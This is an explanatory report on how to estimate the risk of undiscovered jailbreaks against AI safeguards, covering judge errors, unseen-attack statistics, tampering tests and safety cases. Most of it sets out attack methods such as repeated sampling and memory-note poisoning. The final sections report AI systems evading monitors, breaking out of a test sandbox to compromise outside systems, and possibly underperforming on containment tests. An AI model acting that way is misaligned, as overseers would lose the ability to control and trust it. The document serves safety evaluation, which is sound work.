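After a single attempt, the same judge would make the control look 97.7 percent effective. The error grows with the number of attempts because one false alarm makes a request count as broken. A judge may make fewer mistakes on flat refusals than on the answers FAR.AI checked, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.23 percent would produce the same result after 1,000 attempts.

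Missed successes usually matter less, because a judge that misses one success may catch the next. If the judge in the invented case above missed 23.6 percent of successes at random, as FAR.AI's did on average, the measured ASR@1000 would fall only from 78 to about 75 percent. But some judges miss far more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that three general-purpose models used as judges caught between 6 and 65 percent of successful attacks. If the judge in the invented case caught only 6 percent, the measured ASR@1000 would be about 33 percent.

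Biroli's experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Of the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4 percent as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3 percent. Biroli hand-labeled 500 answers from the separate run of 10,000 attempts per request and estimated that only 14 percent of the answers Granite flagged were truly harmful, compared with 79 percent for HarmBench. In that run, Granite counted all 400 requests as broken, but 39 remained unbroken when Biroli required both judges to agree.

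The false alarms were also unevenly spread. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of all answers to these requests, enough to produce a false ASR@100 of about 76 percent. These errors were the most damaging to the forecast because the hardest requests determine the shape of the curve at large N.

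Biroli's forecasts were nonetheless fairly accurate under both judges. A forecast fitted to a judge's verdicts can accurately predict that judge's future verdicts even if most of the attempts judged successful did not actually succeed. The forecasts' accuracy is therefore not evidence that the figures measure harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more human labels. It covers 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, of which people considered only 1,437 harmful. Four widely used judges did little better than chance at distinguishing these from the rest. The sample contained only answers that one judge had already marked as harmful, so these judges would do better on ordinary refusals. It is still a fair sample for repeated attacks, because an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps whatever the judge flags will collect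 the same kind of answers.

Asking the judge several times can remove errors caused by inconsistent verdicts, but not errors the judge makes every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the answer harmful ten times in a row, and measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they switched off the randomness in the judge's verdicts, the drop disappeared, which shows that inconsistent verdicts had caused it. Their evaluation set had only ten requests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

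Some of the increase in success from repeated attempts remains after correcting for false alarms. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests unchanged. The measured success rate was 100 percent with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent with a model judge, and about 42 percent in an informal human review. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling remained highly effective after a correction for false alarms, partly because most of the requests that got past the model's safeguards had produced several harmful answers.

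One real success is enough for a request to count as broken, so testers can check their results by reading the flagged answers to each request only until they find a harmful one. This is manageable for 159 requests, even if the attack made 159,000 attempts. Requests with only one or two flagged answers deserve the closest reading.

### More of the same attack

The forecasts hold only while the attempts stay alike. Feng and colleagues point out that their fitted values describe one attack, model, judge and set of requests, and that changing any of these may change the forecast. Biroli's theory excludes attacks that use earlier responses to improve later attempts. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and drew the test queries from the same source as the queries they had already measured. If an attacker learns from each refusal, p rises from one attempt to the next and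 the formula underestimates ASR@N.

An accurate forecast for one attack can still be useless as an estimate of the total risk, because a different attack may succeed more often. A developer who had tried only the suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini would have predicted that it would break 74 percent of requests within 1,000 attempts, and would have been right to within a percentage point. But random changes to letters and capitals broke 93 percent of the same requests, which the developer could not have predicted from the suffix data.

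## Estimating the risk from attack classes nobody has tried

Nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet, so any estimate of the risk from them has to rely on a substitute. Testers can count the kinds of attack they have seen only once, withhold some known attacks from the people who build the control, or attack with more power than a real attacker would have. They can also try to calculate from the model itself how likely it is to give a harmful answer. The estimate's reliability depends on how closely the substitute resembles a new attack.

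### Kinds of attack seen only once

Suppose that a red team has had 200 successes, has sorted them into kinds, and has seen 12 of those kinds only once. A formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their work on the German Enigma ciphers estimates the probability that the next success will be of a new kind:

kinds seen once / successes = 12/200 = 6%

If we remove one of the 200 successes at random, the chance that none of the other 199 is of the same kind is exactly 12 in 200. The estimate assumes that the next success is about as likely to be of a new kind.

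This also gives a rough figure for residual attack success. If the team made 20,000 attempts to get its 200 successes, its success rate was 1 percent. Perfect fixes for every kind of attack it has seen would lower the rate to about 12 in 20,000, or 0.06 percent, if the same people kept attacking in the same way.

A related formula from ecology, called Chao1, estimates how many kinds remain unseen. If N₁ kinds have appeared once and N₂ kinds twice, the number still unseen is at least about

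N₁² / (2N₂)

With 12 kinds seen once and 8 seen twice, that is nine more kinds, which would share the 6 percent between them.

Two hundred successes are not many for this purpose. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives the average squared error for n successes as approximately

[2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)] / n

In the example, this makes the typical error about 2.6 percentage points. Skorski also proves that the typical error with 200 successes is at most about 5.5 points, whatever the true mix of kinds. A guarantee for a single estimate is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee of this type by McAllester and Ortiz. In this example, it would give 95 percent confidence that the true figure is within 36 points of the estimate, which means anywhere from 0 to 42 percent. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000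 successes.

Better formulas reduce the error only a little. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used an automated search to find estimators with about 80 percent of Good-Turing's average squared error. Such an estimator would reduce the typical error in the example from 2.6 points to about 2.3.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates into software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme ran one for a week on a widely used image library and treated each path through the library's code as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, it was about 0.8 in a million. The library never crashed. Because Böhme would have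 counted any crash as a new kind, these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash the library.

A red team testing one of the most robust models may have no successful attacks to sort into kinds. Böhme avoids this problem by counting the paths a fuzzer takes through code, since a fuzzer takes new paths even when it finds no crash. A chatbot has no obvious counterpart to such a path, though a team could perhaps count the different ways in which a filter's score responds to an attack.

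Chao1 was less steady than Good-Turing in this experiment. Its 12-hour estimate implied about 6,370 paths in total, and its one-day estimate implied about 5,200. The second was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. Böhme also points out that all the statistical claims cover only inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. Similarly, a red team's 6 percent would apply only to that team's next success.

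A low chance that the next case will be of a new kind doesn't mean that few kinds are missing. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates to judge whether a catalog of software vulnerabilities is complete. For one set of categories, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case would be new was 1.1 percent, while the Chao1 estimate was that two categories were still missing.

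In AI red-teaming, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a different method, the Kaplan-Meier curve from medical statistics, to estimate the share of harmful tasks an agent still resists after an attacker has tried a given number of strategies. If the first strategy succeeds on 20 of 100 tasks and the next on 10 of the remaining 80, the agent still resists 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 percent, of the tasks. The curve shows how quickly known strategies stop producing new successes, but it ends at the last strategy tested, so it can't show what an untested one would do.

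### Attackers who change methods, and kinds with no fixed boundaries

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future successful attacks come from the same source as past ones. But attackers switch methods after a repair, so the 0.06 percent in the example could be far too low.

Even a fuzzer adapts enough to make standard risk estimates too low, because it builds new inputs from the ones that reached new code. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's runs, the fuzzer had covered 70.5 percent of the library's code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" understate the risk that remains after testing with such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.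 Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that allow for a fuzzer's adaptation, but people adapt less regularly, so a correction designed for fuzzers may not work for a red team.

Making a separate estimate for each source of attacks partly addresses this problem. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a method that calculates a Good-Turing estimate for each of several "experts" and uses the estimates to choose which one to ask next. A developer could do this for bounty participants, professional testers and automated search, and give more time to whichever group still seems likely to find something new, but the next attacker may not belong to any of these groups.

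The estimate also depends on what the team counts as a kind of attack. If the team in the example sorted its 200 successes into six broad families with at least two members each, the estimate would be zero, but if it treated every difference in wording as a new kind, all 200 would be unique and the estimate would be 100 percent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to conditions that machine-learning systems meet in use, treats the choice of categories as a key step for this reason. Biologists can use ancestry and breeding to separate species, but jailbreaks have no such natural boundaries.

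Jailbreaks that combine several techniques can inflate the Good-Turing estimate. If one success uses five techniques that nobody else has used, counting each technique adds five to the numerator for a single unusual success. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented program in which a single run raises the number of code sections seen once from 4 to 1,021. After 100 runs, Good-Turing puts the probability of finding something new at 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one section seen only once, which gives 0.03. On real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A red team could easily adopt this rule, but it would still have to decide where one technique ends and another begins.

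All these estimates require records of repeated successes, which many organizations don't keep. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests its estimator on artificial data because real bug reports don't show how many users encountered each bug. A bounty program that pays only for the first report of each jailbreak would lose the same information, and could make every kind of jailbreak look as if it had occurred only once.

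Two red teams can estimate how many kinds of attack they have both missed by comparing their lists. If one finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second team found half of what the first one did. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, the total is 30, and the teams have missed five. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions a use of this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how complete a security audit involving language models was. It also warns that the method fails when the lists depend on each other. Two red teams that have read the same papers will tend to find the same kinds of attack. If they shared 14 kinds instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to about 21, the number they had already found between them.

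### Known attacks kept out of development

To imitate a new kind of attack, a developer can sort known attacks into classes, train and adjust the control on some classes, and test it on the rest. The control's results on the held-out classes are a sign of how it might perform against an attack its builders had not foreseen.

Robustness to some attacks sometimes carries over well to others. In the *Rapid Response* experiment, retraining a guard model on a few jailbreaks also made other kinds less successful. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide more detailed evidence in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight training methods to make Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, "unlearn" biology knowledge that someone could misuse. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks that the training had not used and six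 attacks that tampered with the model itself.

The table gives the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
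| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The held-out prompt attacks recovered little of the knowledge, raising accuracy by one or two points for five of the methods and by 14 points for the worst, ELM. But tampering restored most of it for every method except TAR, and the TAR models were barely fluent. A developer who had run only the prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was mostly gone.

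Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while its internal activations are disturbed. Che and colleagues cite three studies in which it improved resistance to held-out types of attack. But in their own test, adding it to RMU hardly changed the effect of the best prompt attack, which raised accuracy by seven points with the training and eight without it.

The small gains from prompts may also reflect which prompts the researchers tried. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack beat Circuit Breakers, a defense based on representation rerouting, 100 percent of the time. That attack had a different goal, to make the model answer harmful requests, so the results are not directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that holding out a few published attacks can make a control look much safer than it is.

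A held-out attack is new to the control but wasn't designed to beat it. In CAISI's tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted most of the old injections but not the one that red teamers designed for it. Attackers can also keep trying until an attack works. If each new class of attack had an independent 10 percent chance of beating a control, an attacker who tried 20 classes would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that worked.

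The number of classes tested also limits the estimate. Suppose a control resists all ten classes held out from its development. Even if those ten were a random sample of all possible classes, up to 26 percent of the others could still beat it, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To lower that upper bound to 1 percent, the control would have to resist 299 classes. If each of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks counted as a class and the control resisted them all, the bound would be about 4 percent. But known attacks are not a random sample, because they are the ones people thought of first.

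Similar attacks must also be kept together, either all used in development or all held out. Che and colleagues found that attacks with similar algorithms tended to succeed on the same models, so testing a control on one gradient-based attack after training it on another reveals little about unfamiliar attacks. Developers also need to be sure that nobody has used the held-out attacks by accident, which is difficult when descriptions of them are widely available online. Che and colleagues dealt with this by adding an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the co-authors affiliated with the institute could see.

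### Attackers with more power than real ones

Che and colleagues test AI models as engineers often test a bridge, with a heavier load than they expect it to carry. A tester who can change a model's weights or activations should be able to get at least as much out of it as someone who can only write prompts. If the stronger attack fails, there is some reason to expect unknown prompt attacks to fail too. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) had already proposed research on whether the stronger kind of attack could improve safety tests.

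To get more test cases, Che and colleagues saved each of the eight unlearned models at eight points during training and added one published model, for a total of 65. Two of the tampering attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, one by adjusting all its weights and the other by training a small set of additional weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of these two attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 models, it recovered at least as much as the UK institute's private attack.

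The exceptions matter because a cautious estimate should err on the high side, and for those models it was too low. The original Llama model, which was not one of the 65, is another exception. The best prompt attack brought its accuracy to 75 percent, and the best tampering attack brought it to only 71 percent. More access doesn't guarantee a better result, since the tester still has to use it well. Most of the 65 models are stages of the same eight training runs, so they don't amount to 65 independent tests.

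Other forms of tampering were more useful for predicting which models were vulnerable than for setting a limit. Success rates for four of them correlated with those of prompt attacks: disturbing the numbers that represent the prompt, disturbing later activations, removing some of the model's weights, and briefly fine-tuning the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The relationship was weaker for the UK institute's attack, and only removing weights and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with its success.

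Che and colleagues then tried to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, using the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. The predictions therefore explained 59 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation) in the first case and 69 percent in the second, a modest improvement.

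The researchers repeated the exercise on nine versions of Llama 3 8B from other developers, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks did. The success rates of tampering and the five prompt attacks were not clearly correlated, which is unsurprising with only nine models. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a private multi-message attack by the company Haize Labs. This is encouraging because Cascade differs considerably from the single-message attacks in the rest of the study, though this result also comes from only nine models.

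The main weakness of fine-tuning as a test is that nearly every model fails it. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, for at most 16 steps, undid every unlearning method that left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points of accuracy. A commercial model with its dangerous knowledge intact would presumably fail too, whether an attacker needed ten minutes or ten weeks to get past its refusals. A failure means the model still has knowledge that some future prompt could reach, but it is little help in estimating how hard that prompt will be to find.

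Fine-tuning the model also doesn't test its external filters. Testers could use extra access to attack those too, for instance by seeing a classifier's exact scores or using its weights to search for inputs it misses. Normally, only the developer can grant such access to a commercial system. It is probably worth granting, because a filter that resisted this kind of attack would be much more reassuring than one that resisted another list of prompts.

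### Probabilities too small to observe

It might be possible to estimate the risk from unknown inputs without anyone finding them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to calculate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

Here x is an input drawn at random from a specified distribution, M(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the output has some property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. Random testing can't measure very small probabilities, because the tester will almost always see no outputs with the property, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

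Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of behavior too rare to find by random testing. The tester draws inputs from a distorted distribution in which the behavior is more common, then corrects for the distortion. If the behavior occurs in one distorted sample in 100, and the distortion made each input that causes it 10⁸ times as likely, the behavior's true probability is 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and Hilton compared this method with fitting a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating into its tail, which needs no examples of the behavior. Importance sampling was more accurate on the small transformer models they tested, and both methods were better than random testing.

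*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. It scores inputs by how close they come to producing the behavior, estimates the chance of moving from each score level to the next, and multiplies those chances. If one input in ten at each level reaches the next, ten levels give a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A thousand inputs per level would be enough for a rough estimate, while random testing would need tens of billions in total.

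These shortcuts bring back part of the original problem. Importance sampling counts only the regions that its distorted distribution covers, so the estimate leaves out any way of producing the behavior that the search misses. Moving up through levels works when inputs can come gradually closer to the behavior, but it may miss a hidden password, which has no effect until every character is right. Extrapolation from internal scores avoids the search, but it works only if the tail of the distribution follows the same pattern as the part the tester has measured.

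The research also studies much simpler behavior than the kind developers worry about. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that one particular token comes next when the model always chooses its most likely token, and the 2026 paper uses the same setting. A harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. A developer could use a classifier's verdict as the property C, but the result would then be the probability that the classifier flags an answer as harmful, which would include the classifier's errors.

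The estimates are also hard to check. According to the 2026 paper, the error measures that Wu and Hilton used fail when an estimate is zero. Their correction requires some true probabilities, which a developer would not know for an event too rare to observe. The paper proposes measures without this defect and stresses that the direction of an error matters, since a low estimate can hide a real failure while a high one leads to false alarms.

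The most serious difficulty is the choice of distribution, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. If only one of them made a model misbehave, the probability of drawing it from a uniform distribution would be about 10⁻⁹⁴, but an attacker who knew the string could use it every time. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ would be consistent with about 10⁷⁴ working attacks. Such estimates are better suited to accidents than to attacks, because the inputs that cause accidents do come from something like a fixed distribution.

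### How new the next attack is likely to be

These estimates will work better the less a new attack differs from old ones. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found that their expert's results overlapped with those of random search, and they conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. The five building blocks that the expert favored most relative to random search all made attacks more successful. Many of the random search attempts used blocks that made little difference or made attacks less successful.

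The overlap is weaker evidence about novelty than it appears, because it shows where the safeguards were weak, not how the attacks worked. Even an entirely new mechanism might succeed most often where a company had done the least work. The expert also had to use the same building blocks as the random search, and might have invented something else without that restriction. Even with the same blocks, the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more subjects much more often than the random ones did, so skill changed what the attacks could do as well as how often they succeeded.

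The *Claudini* study is better evidence on this point, because its AI agents could write any attack algorithm but mostly recombined known methods. But the agents had almost certainly learned about many of those methods in training, and current agents may be better at combining published ideas than at inventing new ones. The study therefore can't show that few new mechanisms remain. It does show that an attack can be dangerous without being new, since the recombined algorithms outperformed the existing ones.

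Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 supports the same conclusion, because it worked by presenting a forbidden task as a permitted one, which is among the oldest ideas in jailbreaking. Some evidence against that conclusion comes from 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed what they called a new attack to break the more robust of two systems, though that could mean a new version of a known mechanism.

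On this evidence, the next successful attack on a well-tested control is more likely to combine or use known mechanisms in a new way than to rely on a new mechanism. Developers should therefore hold out combinations of techniques from training, as well as single techniques, because a control trained on role-play and ciphers separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Red teams should also record which techniques each successful attack used, so that people can later tell whether an attack was new.

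New attack mechanisms seem most likely to appear when the product itself changes. For example, attackers could hide instructions for a chatbot in a web page only after chatbots gained the ability to read web pages. Suppose a developer tests an assistant thoroughly and then lets it keep notes between conversations. An attacker might plant harmless-looking fragments over several weeks that add up to a harmful instruction when the assistant reads its notes together. Neither the red team's list of attack kinds nor the held-out classes could have included this attack, because the feature did not exist. Fine-tuning would have shown what the model knew but not how it would treat its own notes, and a calculation over single prompts would have left the notes out.

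All four methods would miss a harm that nobody had thought to forbid, even without a new feature. Testers would not count it as a success, the held-out tests would not include it, and no one would have written the questions or the property C needed to look for it. More testing of the same kind would not reduce this risk, so a developer also has to plan for a break that no estimate has covered.

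## Safety cases: from test results to a decision to deploy

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on who would attack it, how much harm they could do and how quickly the developer would respond, so an attack success rate alone cannot settle the question. Developers can bring these considerations together in a safety case, which explains in an organized and defensible way why a system is safe enough for a particular use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

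Passing a robustness test establishes less than a full safety case does. Timm and colleagues set a minimum standard: no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds they cover should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They say that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure, and that a full safety case also requires detailed risk modeling.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without controls, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to argue that the assistant, with its controls, raises expected harm by no more than a chosen threshold, such as a number of deaths a year. Experts must first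 agree that helping novices along one particular route is the only way the assistant could exceed that threshold. If they are wrong, the assistant could still be too dangerous even if every later calculation is correct.

### From evasion time to expected harm

Specialists in the threat write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The results produce a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they got answered in a given amount of time.

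Banning red teamers' accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer keeps the accounts open, tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use.

Existing red-teaming programs collect some of this information. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to report how long they spent on each jailbreak. They also counted only queries from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for something else. Self-reported times are rough, though, and the time it takes to find a first jailbreak doesn't show how long it would take to get a long series of requests answered.

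The next step turns time into risk. Clymer and colleagues call this part the uplift model, and in it the expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

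The red team's results affect p(t). If a novice would make Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, and evading the controls for r requests takes an extra time E(r), then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the controls delay a novice but don't change what the novice eventually learns. For example, suppose a novice needs answers to 200 requests and makes ten a day. With an unguarded assistant, this takes 20 days and gives a 5 percent chance of success. If red-teaming suggests that evading the controls adds 80 days, the novice needs 100 days to reach the same 5 percent chance. Suppose also that everyone who makes a serious attempt will spend 20 days on it, only one in ten will spend 100, and nobody succeeds with fewer than 200 answers. The controls then reduce the success rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

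The 80 days in this example come from red-teaming, but somebody has to judge how many people would give up. If three in ten would persist for 100 days, the same red-team result would give a success rate of 1.5 percent. The model also rests on six simplifying assumptions, including that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them err toward overstating the risk.

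### Planning for a public jailbreak

After release, someone might publish a universal jailbreak, which would cut the evasion time to almost nothing, so the hypothetical developer keeps testing the controls for as long as the assistant is in use. Red teamers get months to search for jailbreaks, and they may also look for them online and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has a month, a period Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily, to improve the controls or restrict access.

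To find out whether a month is short enough, they simulate the worst case, in which the controls stop working entirely on a chosen day. Novices begin their attempts on random dates. A novice who is partway through an attempt when the controls fail keeps the chance of success reached so far and then advances at the unguarded speed. Averaged over many runs, the risk in their example takes three months to rise above the threshold, so a developer who needs one month to respond would have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

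This simulation lets the argument account for an attack that nobody foresaw. The developer assumes that an untried class of attack succeeds, so they don't have to describe it or estimate its chance of success. But the three months come from the assumption that a novice needs a long time to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't work for threats where a few requests are enough or the harm follows within days, and leave those as an open problem.

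### Repair time as part of the risk

A simplified example with invented figures shows how much the speed of repair can matter. Suppose novices make 20 serious attempts a year, of which 5 percent would succeed without the controls and 0.5 percent with them. The expected number of successes is then 1 a year without the controls and 0.1 with them.

Now suppose that the controls break completely twice a year, and that each break stays open for 14 days. Attempts succeed at the higher rate for 28 days and at the lower rate for the other 337, so the expected number of successes is

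20 × (0.005 × 337/365 + 0.05 × 28/365) ≈ 0.17

If the developer closes each break in two days, the expected number of successes falls to about 0.11 a year. Each day a break stays open adds about 0.0025 expected successes, so a developer with a limit of 0.15 could have about 20 open days a year, whether from one 20-day break or ten two-day breaks.

Breaks in the controls matter even more when the developer counts only the risk that the assistant adds. If 0.3 percent of attempts would succeed without an AI assistant, the developer can expect 0.06 successes a year anyway. The assistant then adds 0.04 expected successes a year if its controls never break, and 0.11 if they break twice for 14 days each.

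A break begins when an attacker first has a working jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If a break lasts 14 days and the developer hears of it only after 12, faster retraining can shorten it by two days at most. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that outsiders often have no way to tell the developer about a jailbreak. A reporting channel may therefore reduce risk as much as a better classifier.

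Restricting access to a model is usually quicker than repairing its controls. Anthropic closed the bypass of Claude Fable 5's controls by switching the model off three days after release, and the model returned with a new classifier more than two weeks later. Developers of open-weight models can't restrict access after release, so a bypass of those models' controls is permanent.

The example leaves out two ways a break could do more damage. A published jailbreak may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts triple on days when a break is open, the expected successes rise to 0.32 a year with two 14-day breaks and to 0.13 with two 2-day breaks. A novice could also collect months' worth of answers before the developer closes the break. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices gain little from extra answers in a single day, but this seems doubtful for a novice who expects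 a repair. On the other hand, a novice who needs repeated help over several months would get little of it in a two-day break.

### What the tests measure and what experts judge

The table separates the measured parts of this example from the parts that depend on judgement.

| Input | Invented value | What tests can supply | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | Nothing | The whole figure |
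| Success rate without the controls | 5% | The unguarded model's abilities | How much those abilities would help a real novice |
| Success rate with the controls | 0.5% | The time red teamers need to evade the controls | How long a novice would keep trying |
| Breaks a year | 2 | Breaks that red teams and bounty participants have found so far | Unreported breaks and future ones |
| Days each break stays open | 14 or 2 | Repair times in drills and past incidents | How long a break goes unnoticed |

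To estimate harm from the number of successes, the developer also needs the average damage per success, which red-teaming can't measure either. In Clymer and colleagues' outline, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several of the main claims, including that the test requests represent what novices would ask.

Some of the other evidence that Clymer and colleagues gave in 2025 is out of date. Their argument requires the model to behave the same way in tests as it does in use. They supported this partly by saying that models did not seem able to fake good behavior well enough to pass safety testing, and that the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer would have to check both points again for a 2026 model. GPT-6 Astra has sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to, and OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment without anyone telling them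 to attack the company they reached.

### OpenAI's containment tests

That escape happened in July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

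In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. This applies safety cases to training, well before the public can use the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that its own can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted. Its published guidelines are therefore a first step toward safety cases, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

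On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into the stages of research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm.

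OpenAI continually tests this isolation by having several of its strongest models work together to try to reach the internet or cross another boundary. The test is relevant because the attackers are the same kind of system that OpenAI wants to contain. If they fail, the result still applies only to the models that took part, and the next model in training may be stronger. The models could also fail because they held back their effort.

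OpenAI has also worked on its response time, and its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. An incident on September 20 shows that the time taken to reach that decision matters too. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the person began checking, and halting output faster does little to shorten it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

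### The UK institute's guidance

The example safety case follows five steps from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then lists the safeguards, including measures to keep them effective over time. It gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute recommends that outsiders either collect some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence.

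Reassessment on a fixed schedule may miss a change that undermines the safety case between assessments. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which covers systems of several AI agents, recommends a new certification after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or the rules it works under. By this standard, Anthropic would have needed a new certification when it narrowed Fable 5's biology block. The paper also includes a place in the safety case for "defeaters", facts that would make the argument fail.

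### Testers who are too weak or too close to the developer

If the red team is less capable than the real attackers, the measured evasion time will be too long and the estimated risk too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with limited access or resources are especially likely to miss problems.

Clymer and colleagues reply that their red team only has to be better than a typical novice. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards and gives them at least the access and resources a novice would have. This is reasonable for novices working alone, but a skilled hobbyist may find a jailbreak that the red team missed and publish it for novices to use. Testing before release is therefore not enough, even if only novices intend harm.

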